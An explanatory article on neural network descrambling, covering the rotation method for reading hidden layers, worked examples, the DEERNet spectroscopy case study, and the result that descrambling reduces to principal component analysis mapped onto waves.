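# Descrambling and the theoretical limits of explaining neural networks

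## Why the hidden layers of a trained network are hard to read

Neural network descrambling is a method for interpreting artificial neural networks. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*. They rotated the signals inside a small network to make them as smooth as possible, then used the result to work out what each layer did. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024) solved the underlying optimisation problem exactly in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*. Their solution lets researchers ask how much of the descrambled result comes from the network. It is also part of a wider body of theorems and experiments on how far networks can be explained.

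Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but this leaves a human reader far from interpretability, which Amey and colleagues describe, roughly, as "the possibility of finding out why and how it works". Size is part of the difficulty, but another part appears even in a network with two hidden units.

### A network small enough to work by hand

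A feed-forward network passes data in one direction, from an input through one or more hidden layers to an output. With a single hidden layer it is the function

y = W₂ φ(W₁ x).

Here x is a list of input numbers and y a list of output numbers. The weight matrices W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Each row of W₁ belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. Multiplying that row by the input, entry by entry, and adding the products gives a weighted sum called the unit's preactivation. The activation function φ then acts on each preactivation separately. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Finally, W₂ forms weighted sums of the results. Without φ, the two matrices would combine into one, and the hidden layer would add nothing. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum. The formula can leave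 it out because a bias works like the weight on an extra input fixed at 1.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, where W₁ has the rows (3, 8) and (4, −6), W₂ is the single row (1, 2), and φ is ReLU. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units have the preactivations 3 + 8 = 11 and 4 − 6 = −2. ReLU turns these into 11 and 0, and the output is 1 × 11 + 2 × 0 = 11. For the input (1, −1), the preactivations are −5 and 10, ReLU turns these into 0 and 10, and the output is 20. Descrambling works on the matrix S, which has the preactivations of each example as a column, here (11, −2) and (−5, 10).

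### Swapping two hidden units

Exchanging the two hidden units swaps the rows of W₁, which become (4, −6) and (3, 8), and the entries of W₂, which become (2, 1).

| Input | Order of hidden units | Preactivations | After φ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | original | (11, −2) | (11, 0) | 11 |
| (1, 1) | swapped | (−2, 11) | (0, 11) | 11 |
| (1, −1) | original | (−5, 10) | (0, 10) | 20 |
| (1, −1) | swapped | (10, −5) | (10, 0) | 20 |

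The outputs agree for these two inputs, and they would agree for any other. To see why, write the network one hidden unit at a time, as Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) do in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*:

y = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x),

where wⱼ holds the weights into hidden unit j and aⱼ the weights out of it. A sum has the same value whatever the order of its terms. A layer of n hidden units therefore has n! (n factorial) equivalent orders, which for 80 units is about 7 × 10¹¹⁸. In a deeper network each hidden layer has its own free choice of order. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) sets this apart from a stronger assumption, that the inputs and outputs have no order either.

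The stronger assumption is false for many kinds of data. The network that Amey and colleagues studied takes 256 readings of a signal at successive times and returns 256 values of a probability distribution over distance. Training compares each output with the correct value for that distance, calculates how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Swapping two outputs would normally increase the error, so the data determine the order of the inputs and outputs. They don't determine the order of the hidden units, because rearranging those units along with their weights leaves the error unchanged. Which hidden unit ends up with which function therefore depends on the random initial weights.

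Amey and colleagues call such weight matrices "scrambled". In an image of their network's first weight matrix, the horizontal axis represents time, but the order of the rows is arbitrary, so rows 17 and 18 need not be more closely related than rows 17 and 60. Convolutional networks are a partial exception because they slide the same small filter along the input, and the filter's positions give the hidden units some order.

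The hidden units can be ordered in 10¹¹⁸ ways, too many to search for a readable order, and even the best order might not be readable. Descrambling instead searches over rotations of the hidden signals. Rotations can blend units as well as reorder them, and an optimiser can change them gradually.

### Rotations, principal components and singular values

An orthogonal matrix is a rotation or reflection, a change of coordinates that keeps all lengths and angles. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates every vector in the plane by about 53 degrees. It sends (5, 0) to (3, 4), which still has length 5. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is also orthogonal and performs the swap from the last section. Because φ acts on one unit at a time, a swap gives the same result whether it is applied before or after φ, but a general rotation does not.

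A rotation preserves the distance between every pair of points, so a method that uses only distances gives the same result before and after the rotation. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that this is true of the standard ways of comparing one network with another, or with a brain. Such comparisons cannot detect whatever the individual units might mean.

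An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue also flips the direction. For example, the matrix C with rows (73, −36) and (−36, 52) sends (0.8, −0.6) to (80, −60), which is 100 times the original vector, and sends (0.6, 0.8) to (15, 20), which is 25 times the original. So C has eigenvalues 100 and 25, and the corresponding eigenvectors are at right angles.

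This C comes from the small network above. For each example, take the column s of preactivations and form the table s sᵀ of all products of its entries. The column (11, −2) gives the rows (121, −22) and (−22, 4), and the column (−5, 10) gives (25, −50) and (−50, 100). Their average is C, the second-moment matrix of the hidden layer. Its eigenvectors, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, are the principal components of the preactivations. The leading one, (0.8, −0.6), is the direction in which the hidden signals are strongest, with a mean square of 100 against 25 in the other direction. Neither direction coincides with a single hidden unit. (Textbook principal component analysis usually subtracts the average signal first. Sule and colleagues do not, and the difference matters when the average is far from zero.)

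The singular value decomposition (SVD) does something similar for any matrix, square or not. It factors W into U diag(σ) Vᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions, the numbers σ are gains, and the columns of U are output directions. For W₁, the input (0, 1) produces (8, −6), which is 10 times (0.8, −0.6), and the input (1, 0) produces (3, 4), which is 5 times (0.6, 0.8), so the gains are 10 and 5. The input directions here are the two inputs themselves, but in most matrices they are mixtures of the inputs. Amey and colleagues interpret the three parts in engineering terms, as the signals a layer is tuned to receive, the amplification of each, and the signals it sends on in response.

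In the example, the output directions of W₁ equal the principal components of the preactivations, and the eigenvalues 100 and 25 are the squares of the gains. The directions match because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) together have equal strength in every direction, so all the structure in C comes from the weights. In general, principal components depend on the data as well as the weights. If (1, 1) were the only example, the same weights would give a leading principal component in the direction of (11, −2).

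The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, and in the SVD it affects only the output directions. After the swap, W₁ has the same gains and input directions, but the output direction (0.8, −0.6) becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.8, 0.6). Amey and colleagues found the SVD of a raw weight matrix uninformative beyond its gains because its singular vectors on the hidden side are as scrambled as the matrix itself.

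### Hidden units in language models

Most large language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input. Each layer adds to that vector the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network like the one above. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾ in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each MLP neuron, a hidden unit of that small network, adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The activation function acts on each MLP neuron separately but does not act directly on the coordinates of the residual stream, so there is less reason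 to expect those coordinates to be meaningful.

Explanations of trained networks take several forms. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is thought to carry out some behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output.

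Apart from their arbitrary order, single neurons looked unreadable because many of them respond to several unrelated inputs, and researchers built sparse autoencoders to address this. Recent work makes the contents of a single neuron look more legible than most of the field assumed a few years ago. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which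 is easier than telling closely related passages apart. The order of the neurons remains arbitrary, and a person who understands each one still has to work out how thousands of them combine.

### Four things that "limit" can mean

One possible limit on explanation is ambiguity, where several explanations fit one network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many circuits inside the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any given circuit. They use the statistical term "identifiable" for an explanation that is the only one to meet the chosen standards, and the explanations they found were not identifiable.

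Conversely, one explanation may fit several networks that compute different things, and this is easier to overlook. For example, a description of W₁ by its gains and input directions alone also fits the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (5, 0). With the same φ and W₂, a network using that matrix turns the input (1, 1) into 20, whereas the original network gives 11. Theiss and colleagues show that whole patterns of hidden activity can also be highly correlated in networks that implement different functions.

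A good explanation may exist but take too long to find. Just choosing which of 80 hidden units to include in a circuit allows 2⁸⁰ combinations, about 10²⁴. Méloux and colleagues, citing Adolfi and colleagues, say that listing all possible circuits is computationally intractable in complex models, which is why practical methods score components one at a time.

Finally, an explanation may be too long to read. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the network, and measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Any explanation much simpler than the network must then disagree with it on some inputs, though those inputs may be rare or unimportant. Rao also shows that an explanation of the network's behaviour in one region of its inputs can be much simpler than one that covers all of its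 behaviour.

One of these limits can apply to a network without the others. Computing a descrambled matrix takes little compute, and the result is small enough to plot, so the results on descrambling mainly concern ambiguity and insensitivity. Sule and colleagues show that the best descrambler is not unique. They also show that, with enough data and inputs of equal strength in every direction, the descrambled weights can converge to a form that keeps the matrix's gains and input directions but replaces its output directions with standard waves. These results do not prove that explanation is impossible. The drawbacks they name are specific to descrambling, which can miss nonlinear mechanisms and patterns that stretch across layers, and they propose extending the method. The word "limits" in their title is partly meant in the calculus sense, since their central theorem describes what descramblers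 converge to as the number of examples grows.

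## How descrambling works and what it found in one network

Descrambling depends on an assumption that Amey and colleagues state at the outset without proof, that every layer of a trained network has a form that would make its function clear "to a competent human" and that a linear change of coordinates leads to it. An optimiser will return some change of coordinates for any layer, whether or not the result is readable, so the evidence for the assumption has to come from how well people can interpret the results.

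### Rotating the hidden signals

To look at a layer in new coordinates without changing what the network computes, Amey and colleagues insert a matrix P, the descrambler, together with its inverse. A network with one hidden layer becomes

y = W₂ φ(P⁻¹ P W₁ x).

P⁻¹ cancels P, so the output stays the same. A person then reads PW₁ instead of the weights W₁, and PS instead of the signals S.

The small network's first weight matrix, W₁, has the rows (3, 8) and (4, −6). If P is the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), then PW₁ has the rows (−1.4, 9.6) and (4.8, 2.8), and the input (1, 1) gives the rotated signals 8.2 and 7.6 instead of 11 and −2. Applying P⁻¹ before ReLU restores 11 and −2, so the output is still 11. If ReLU were applied first, it would leave 8.2 and 7.6 unchanged, P⁻¹ would then restore the −2 too late for ReLU to set it to zero, and the output would be 7.

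P can also go after the activation function, as in W₂ P⁻¹ P φ(W₁ x). In that case the matrix to read is W₂P⁻¹.

Amey and colleagues want P to be linear, so that the descrambled form of a sum of signals is the sum of their descrambled forms. They also want it to be invertible, so that no information disappears. Matrices of this kind form what mathematicians call a group: applying two of them in turn gives another, and each has an inverse. Hence the "descrambler groups" in the paper's title. The group should also include every reordering of the hidden units and be continuous. Amey and colleagues settled on rotations, partly because physical signals often have several equivalent versions that differ by a rotation, such as a signal and its cosine transform. (Strictly, swapping two units is a reflection, but a swap that also reverses the sign of one unit is a rotation.)

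### Scoring smoothness

The search also needs a numerical measure of readability. For signals that vary over time, Amey and colleagues chose smoothness, measured by the squared size of the second derivative along the list of hidden units. The second derivative at one position in the list is roughly the sum of the two neighbouring values minus twice the value at that position. It is zero along a straight line and large at a sharp corner.

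Suppose four hidden units, arranged in a ring, carry the signal (0, 4, 2, 2). The second derivatives are 6, −6, 2 and −2, and the score, which is the sum of their squares, is 80. Reordering the values to (0, 2, 4, 2) changes the second derivatives to 4, 0, −4 and 0 and lowers the score to 32. Amey and colleagues calculate the derivative with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies and also treats the units as a ring.

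With D for the matrix that takes the second derivative, descrambling looks for the P that minimises

‖DPS‖²,

which is the sum of the scores over all the training examples. If P could be any matrix at all, P = 0 would win, because it turns every signal into a row of zeros, and zeros are perfectly smooth. Requiring an inverse rules out P = 0 but doesn't solve the problem. Halving every signal is invertible, and it cuts the score to a quarter. Keeley (2024), in *An Application of Artificial Intelligence to a Linear Inverse Problem*, a doctoral thesis by one of the method's developers, gives this shrinking as the reason to allow only orthogonal matrices, which preserve length.

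Even so, a rotation can make any single signal flat. If (0, 2, 4, 2) were the only example, some rotation would turn it into four equal numbers of about 2.45, with a score of zero. But rotations also preserve angles, so two signals at right angles can't both become flat. Amey and colleagues use a whole training set, so P can smooth some directions only by leaving others rougher. Sule and colleagues later worked out the best compromise exactly, in terms of principal components.

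The score applies to the signals, not the weights. Amey and colleagues stress that requiring the columns of PW₁ to be smooth would be a different and stricter condition, because a matrix with jagged entries can still produce intelligible signals.

### Searching with the Cayley transform

An optimiser works by nudging numbers up or down, and the entries of a rotation matrix don't allow this. After a change to just one entry, the matrix is usually no longer a rotation. Amey and colleagues get around the problem with the Cayley transform, which builds a rotation from a matrix Q that is free to vary:

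P = (I + Q)⁻¹ (I − Q).

Here I is the identity matrix, and Q is antisymmetric, meaning that entries in mirrored positions across the diagonal are equal and opposite. With two hidden units, Q has the rows (0, q) and (−q, 0), and multiplying out gives

P = 1/(1 + q²) × the matrix with rows (1 − q², −2q) and (2q, 1 − q²).

Setting q = 0 gives P = I, which leaves the layer unchanged. Setting q = ½ gives the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the rotation used above. For n hidden units, Q contains n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, or 3,160 for a layer of 80. The matrix exponential is the more familiar way to turn an antisymmetric matrix into a rotation, but Amey and colleagues found that its derivatives required a lot of computation and its numerical accuracy was poor.

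The supplement to the paper derives how the score changes with Q:

−2 (I + Q)⁻ᵀ [DᵀD] P [SSᵀ] (I + P)ᵀ.

The two factors in square brackets stay the same throughout the search, so a program needs to compute them only once. The training data appear only in SSᵀ, which is the second-moment matrix C multiplied by the number of examples. For 80 hidden units this is an 80 by 80 table, however large the training set, and the program can build it up one example at a time. The search uses L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the score from its recent steps. Amey and colleagues conclude that any hardware able to train a network can also descramble it.

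### Other scores, and a network for speech

Smoothness is a reasonable target when a layer handles signals in time. For other data, Amey and colleagues suggest scores based on periodicity, locality, entropy, or the brightness and colour statistics expected of images. They leave the choice to the user and warn that it may take "much creativity".

They tried an alternative to the smoothness score on a network that removes background noise from speech recordings. The network's input is a piece of a spectrum made up of 1,032 numbers, one for each of 129 frequencies at 8 successive moments. Smoothness is a poor guide here because there is no reason to expect neighbouring frequencies to have similar strengths. But a layer that mainly weakens unwanted frequencies should pass each of the others to its own place in the output, so its large weights should lie on the diagonal of the matrix. One version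 of the new score is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of PW, and another is the sum of their squares, with the aim of making the score as large as possible. Both are calculated directly from the weights, unlike the smoothness score.

Keeley illustrates the idea with the matrix whose rows are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). It seems to mix its two inputs, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into the identity. The right P does the same for any rotation matrix, so a clean diagonal can result largely from the search for P.

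In the speech network, maximising the sum of squares brought only about half of the matrix's norm (its overall size) onto the main diagonal. The rest gathered on diagonals that link different moments. Amey and colleagues interpreted the main diagonal as a soft low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and weakens high ones. The other diagonals seemed to average or cancel frequencies between moments, but they left the exact mechanism to specialists in signal processing. Descrambling therefore revealed structure in what had looked like noise, but it did not fully explain the layer.

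### The problem DEERNet solves

The main test case was DEERNet, a family of networks from structural biology. Worswick, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*, trained them to interpret data from double electron-electron resonance (DEER), a technique for measuring distances of a few nanometres within molecules. Researchers typically attach magnetic tags, each with an unpaired electron, to two points on a protein. The magnetic interaction between the two electrons makes the measured signal oscillate at a frequency proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between them, so tags 2 nanometres apart give a frequency eight times as high as tags 4 nanometres apart.

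Proteins flex, and a sample contains a great many copies in different shapes. The experiment therefore records a sum of oscillations from a whole distribution of distances p(r):

Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr,

where γ(r, t) is the known signal from a single pair at distance r. Going from p to Γ is easy. Going back is what mathematicians call an ill-posed problem, because a tiny change in the signal can correspond to a large change in the distribution. Real recordings also contain noise, and a slowly decaying baseline caused by tags on other molecules.

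The usual remedy is Tikhonov regularisation, which finds a distribution that fits the signal and has a small second derivative. Amey and colleagues later used the same measure of roughness for descrambling. Tikhonov regularisation works well on simple systems, but it broadens narrow peaks and can split broad ones.

Worswick and colleagues trained their networks on simulated data because too few real measurements have known answers. They generated random distributions with up to three peaks, computed the corresponding signals, and added noise and baselines. The trained networks also gave the right answer for a distribution with four peaks, which suggests that they had learned a fairly general way of inverting the integral. On real data from a plant protein, their results were nearly identical to those of regularisation. They did worse on a rigid molecule with a very narrow, lopsided distribution,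 for which they returned a symmetric peak.

Amey and colleagues chose the simplest DEERNet for their main analysis. It has two layers of weights:

p = logsig(W₂ tanh(W₁ x)).

Tanh squeezes each preactivation into the range from −1 to 1, and logsig(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the outputs positive, as probabilities have to be. The network's 256 inputs and 256 outputs have a natural order, but the link dimension, which joins the two matrices, does not. Amey and colleagues reduced the link dimension to 80 by dropping directions with insignificant singular values. The analysis leaves out biases, but they seem to matter little here, since Worswick and colleagues found that networks trained without them performed just as well.

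### What the two layers appeared to do

In its raw form, the first weight matrix looks like noise. Descrambling it for smoothness produced a pattern of interlocking waves, which suggested to Amey and colleagues that the layer was doing something to frequencies, so they applied a Fourier transform to both sides of the matrix. Each entry of the transformed matrix gives the amount of one input frequency that the layer sends to one output frequency. An ordinary filter weakens some frequencies but doesn't shift any, so it would appear as a diagonal line.

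The entries for high frequencies were small, as in a low-pass filter that removes noise. Amey and colleagues identified a gap at frequency zero as a notch filter, which blocks one narrow band. This removes the baseline, because the baseline doesn't oscillate. Between zero and the high frequencies, the large entries followed a cubic curve, where a plain filter would have a straight line. The layer appeared to be taking the cube root of each frequency. This makes physical sense, since a frequency proportional to 1/r³ has a cube root proportional to 1/r. For example, a pair of tags 2 nanometres apart and a pair 4 nanometres apart produce frequencies in a ratio of eight to one, which the layer would reduce to two to one.

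For the second layer, Amey and colleagues placed the descrambler after tanh. The output side of W₂ is already ordered by distance, so only the link side needed descrambling. They jointly minimised the roughness of the incoming signals and the roughness of W₂ along the link dimension. The descrambled matrix appeared to map fast oscillations to short distances and slow oscillations to long ones, much as the physics requires.

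In a singular value decomposition of this matrix, the input directions were slightly distorted sine waves. Amey and colleagues compared this to frequency-division multiplexing, in which engineers send several signals through one channel at different frequencies. The output directions resembled Chebyshev polynomials, a family of functions that includes 2x² − 1 and 4x³ − 3x. These swing between −1 and 1, more quickly towards the ends of the interval. Rotating the link side doesn't change the output directions of W₂, so the polynomial shapes must already have been in the raw matrix.

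The polynomials may explain how the network copes with an ill-posed problem. W₂ uses only polynomials of fairly low order, which oscillate less than a 256-point grid would allow, so their sums cannot be very jagged. The final logsig function then turns these sums into peaks. Amey and colleagues could not say why training had produced Chebyshev polynomials in particular, but they considered the network "completely interpreted".

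### Rebuilding DEERNet from standard parts

To check the interpretation, Amey and colleagues built a replacement for the network from components that engineers already understand. For the first layer they used two finite impulse response filters, in which each output value is a weighted sum of nearby input values. One blocked frequency zero and the other blocked high frequencies. They chose the cut-offs to approximately match the patterns in the Fourier picture.

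A single matrix M did the remaining work, which combined the cube-root step from the first layer with the conversion from time to distance in the second. They found M by minimising

‖MG − R‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where the columns of R are known distance distributions and the columns of G are the signals that those distributions produce. The first term makes M recover the distributions from the signals. The second keeps the entries of M small, so that M does not amplify noise too much, and λ sets the balance between the two.

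On a simulated measurement with a known answer, the filters removed the noise and the baseline, and M returned a distribution that agreed reasonably well with the true one. Amey and colleagues describe the performance as similar to the networks'. Across a large set of inputs, however, they occasionally had to adjust the filters' frequency bands to match the network's performance. They report that these adjustments always had a physical explanation.

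The reconstruction shows that filtering followed by a regularised inversion can do roughly what DEERNet does. This may be the most useful result for a chemist, since every step has a known purpose. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism inside the network. Amey and colleagues fitted M to simulated physics instead of copying it from W₂, so M would work whether or not W₂ contained Chebyshev polynomials. The reconstruction also has no equivalent of the tanh between the layers, and its filters sometimes needed retuning, whereas the network handles all of its inputs with one fixed set of weights. Replacing W₁ with the two filters and the cube-root step, while keeping the trained W₂, would test more directly what the first layer does.

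DEERNet estimates its own uncertainty by comparing the outputs of 100 networks, each trained separately from different random weights. Amey and colleagues found the same interpretation in all 100, apart from circular shifts along the link dimension, overall signs, and the phases of frequency components (where each wave starts). The shifts and signs don't matter, because the numbering can begin anywhere on a ring of hidden units, and reversing the sign of every signal leaves its roughness unchanged.

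This agreement makes it unlikely that the patterns arose by chance from one set of starting weights. But all 100 networks learned the same task from the same kind of simulated data, and Amey and colleagues descrambled them all with the same score. A pattern that came from the data or the score would also appear in all 100, a possibility that Sule and colleagues later examined for the first layer.

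### How much depends on the reader

Amey and colleagues found it "discomfiting" how much specialist knowledge they needed to recognise what the descrambled matrices did. They concede that the wave pattern in the first layer may still mean nothing to a non-specialist, but add that the raw matrix meant nothing to anyone. They advise establishing each layer's role with other methods first, then using descrambling for the details. In the thesis, Keeley more bluntly calls the interpretations "subjective" and dependent on prior knowledge of the problem.

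Before descrambling the second layer, the researchers expected it to convert time into distance, because they had already decided that the first layer was a filter. This was sensible, since the network has to make the conversion somewhere, but it means that their interpretation of the second layer was not fully independent of their interpretation of the first.

A DEERNet with three layers of weights shows how far interpretations can diverge. In the supplement, Amey and colleagues report that its first and last layers resembled those of the smaller network, while the middle layer inverted the phases of some frequencies and not others. They suggested an elaborate explanation in which the middle layer acted as a bridge between the two families of orthogonal matrices, rotations and reflections, a function they named "group embedding". No gradual change leads from one family to the other, so training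 could get stuck if the task required a matrix from one family and the random starting weights lay near the other.

As a test, they checked the determinant of the middle matrix. It was negative, which indicates a reflection. But a random square matrix has a negative determinant half the time, so this was weak evidence.

Keeley, who had descrambled that middle layer for the original paper, later applied the method to DEERNets with three to five layers. The first and last layers did the same jobs as in the two-layer network. This time, however, Keeley judged the phase shifts in the middle to be arbitrary, with "no clear purpose", and found that later layers often reversed them. The middle layers presumably do something, because accuracy improves with depth. Worswick and colleagues measured an average relative error of 9.0% with two layers and 6.9% with five. Keeley guessed that the middle layers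 remove more noise, since a Fourier transform makes their descrambled matrices roughly diagonal, as it would for a filter. Keeley's thesis doesn't mention group embedding.

### Later applications

Published uses of descrambling have stayed close to DEERNet. Sule and colleagues descrambled the two-layer network again to test their theory. Keeley, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) relied on the original interpretation for a design decision in *Neural networks in pulsed dipolar spectroscopy*, a practical guide for users of the software. They had only an approximate formula for simulating the training baselines for one type of experiment. They argued that this was good enough because DEERNet was known to contain a digital filter that destroys the baseline, so the network only had to see the general kind of signal to remove. Overall, they judged DEERNet to be "not fully transparent, but it is translucent".

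However, the network in that guide was a newer version of the one that had been interpreted. It had six blocks of layers instead of two layers, used the softplus activation function instead of tanh, and had an extra step that rescaled and shifted the signals inside each block. The evidence for the filter came from the older design. The new network may well contain the filter too, since the task is the same and the filter appeared at every depth that Keeley examined, but those deeper networks also used tanh.

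DEERNet is still in use. *A biased allosteric modulator functions as a molecular glue* (2025) studied how a drug-like molecule makes copies of a cell receptor stick together in pairs. It processed its DEER measurements with both DEERNet and Tikhonov regularisation and reported the average of the two results. Scientists can work this way without interpreting the network, because Tikhonov regularisation provides a check on DEERNet.

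No published work appears to apply descrambling to transformers. Computing power is probably not the main obstacle, since Q would have about 8.4 million free numbers for a layer of 4,096 hidden units, which is small by the standards of language models. Choosing a score is harder. DEERNet takes a signal in time and outputs a smooth curve, so the signals in between are plausibly smooth too. A language model handles words, and nobody has shown that putting its hidden activations into a smooth order would make them easier to understand.

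## The exact solution: descrambling as principal component analysis

Amey and colleagues searched for the smoothest rotation numerically, in small steps. Sule and colleagues showed that a formula gives this rotation directly. The rotation maps each principal component of the hidden signals to a wave, with the strongest component mapped to the smoothest wave. For a layer the size of DEERNet's, a standard eigenvalue routine can compute the rotation in well under a second.

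### Rewriting the score

The squared size of a matrix M equals the trace of MᵀM, where the trace (Tr) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The smoothness score is therefore

‖DPS‖² = Tr(SᵀPᵀDᵀDPS) = Tr(PᵀAPSSᵀ), with A = DᵀD.

The second step moves Sᵀ from the front of the product to the back, which does not change the trace. Dividing by the number of examples turns SSᵀ into the second-moment matrix C and gives the average score per example, Tr(PᵀAPC). The definition of smoothness affects this score only through A, and the network and its data affect it only through C.

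For symmetric matrices A and B, Tr(PᵀAPB) is called the Brockett function, after Roger Brockett, who published on it in 1989 in connection with matching problems. *KernelGPA* (2023) uses it outside neural networks, in a method for mapping scenes that change shape. Descrambling relies on a property that *KernelGPA* credits to Brockett. The function is largest when the eigenvalues of the two matrices are paired in the same order, and smallest when they are paired in opposite orders.

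### Pairing components with waves

For hidden units on a ring, the eigenvectors of A are waves. The smoothest is a flat line. The next two are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle around the ring, the two after that complete two cycles, and so on. Each wave's eigenvalue is its roughness when the wave is scaled to unit length.

For example, the signal (0, 2, 4, 2), which scored 32 in the last section, equals 2 × (1, 1, 1, 1) minus 2 × (1, 0, −1, 0). The flat part adds nothing to the score. The other part has a squared length of 8 and an eigenvalue of 4, so it contributes 8 × 4 = 32.

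To find the best P, let the columns of T be the waves, from smoothest to roughest, with eigenvalues ω₁ ≤ ω₂ ≤ … ≤ ωₙ. Let the columns of U be the principal components, from strongest to weakest, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Define R = TᵀPU, which is orthogonal because all three factors are. Substituting A = TΩTᵀ and C = UΛUᵀ, where Ω and Λ are diagonal matrices of eigenvalues, gives

Tr(PᵀAPC) = Σᵢⱼ ωᵢ λⱼ Rᵢⱼ².

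Here Rᵢⱼ² is the fraction of component j that P places on wave i. Since R is orthogonal, the fractions in each row and each column add up to 1. Garrett Birkhoff proved that any such table is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings, in which each component goes entirely to one wave. The score is then the same weighted average of the pairings' scores, so no rotation can do better than the best pairing. *A survey of hidden convex optimization* (2019) lists this kind of problem as an example for a similar reason. The set of orthogonal matrices is curved and hard to search, but the problem is equivalent to minimising a linear function over a convex set.

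The best pairing follows from the rearrangement inequality. Suppose a component of strength 8 is on a wave of roughness 16 and a component of strength 1 is on the flat wave. Together they add 8 × 16 + 1 × 0 = 128 to the score. Exchanging the waves reduces this to 16. An exchange of this kind helps whenever a stronger component is on a rougher wave than a weaker one, so the minimum pairs the strongest component with the smoothest wave, the next strongest with the next smoothest, and so on down. R is then the identity matrix, which means that

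P = TUᵀ,

and the minimum score per example is λ₁ω₁ + λ₂ω₂ + … + λₙωₙ.

This is Lemma 1 of Sule and colleagues, who prove it differently. They loosen the requirement that P be orthogonal, solve the easier eigenvalue problem that results, and check that its solution meets the original requirement. Their equation 12 has ωᵢ² where the minimum should have ωᵢ. They define ωᵢ as an eigenvalue of A, whereas the square would be correct if ωᵢ were a singular value of D. This error doesn't affect the formula for P, because the eigenvalues of DᵀD are never negative and squaring them keeps their order.

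### Four hidden units

With four hidden units on a ring, the waves at unit length are

- ½(1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0
- (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, each with eigenvalue 4
- ½(1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 16.

Suppose that the principal components of the hidden signals have eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1.

| Strength of component | Wave's roughness, best pairing | Added to score | Wave's roughness, worst pairing | Added to score |
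|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 128 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | | 152 |

On average, a random rotation places a quarter of each component on each wave, so its expected score is (0 + 4 + 4 + 16) × (8 + 4 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 90. Descrambling therefore removes a little over half of the roughness left by a random rotation. It can't remove the rest, because P has to put something on the roughest wave.

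In the simplest network with these eigenvalues, the four units have mean squares of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the product of any two different units averages to zero, so each unit is a principal component. The raw score is 90 however the units are ordered, because a signal confined to one unit is equally rough wherever that unit sits on the ring, and only blending the units can lower it. The best P turns the signals (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) into s₁ times the flat wave, plus s₂ times the cosine, and so on, so the first position on the new ring carries s₁/2 + s₂/√2 + s₄/2. If each original unit had a clear meaning, this smoothest version would hide it.

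### What the formula adds to principal component analysis

The formula shows that descrambling is principal component analysis of the hidden signals, followed by a change to a basis of waves that depends only on the number of units and the choice of D. Amey and colleagues had presented descrambling as an improvement on principal component analysis, which they equated with the SVD for weight matrices, but the two methods are much closer than this suggests.

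Descrambling solves the problem of arbitrary order. Swapping two hidden units swaps the corresponding rows of both U and W, and the swaps cancel in UᵀW. The descrambled matrix PW = TUᵀW is therefore the same for every order of the units, as long as the signs are chosen the same way. But UᵀW already has this property before multiplication by T turns it into waves.

Lemma 1 also covers the joint score that Amey and colleagues used for DEERNet's second layer. If H holds the signals after tanh, and the score is the roughness of H plus that of W₂ along the link dimension, it equals

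Tr(PᵀAP(HHᵀ + W₂ᵀW₂)).

This is another Brockett function, so the best P is again TUᵀ, where U now contains the eigenvectors of HHᵀ + W₂ᵀW₂.

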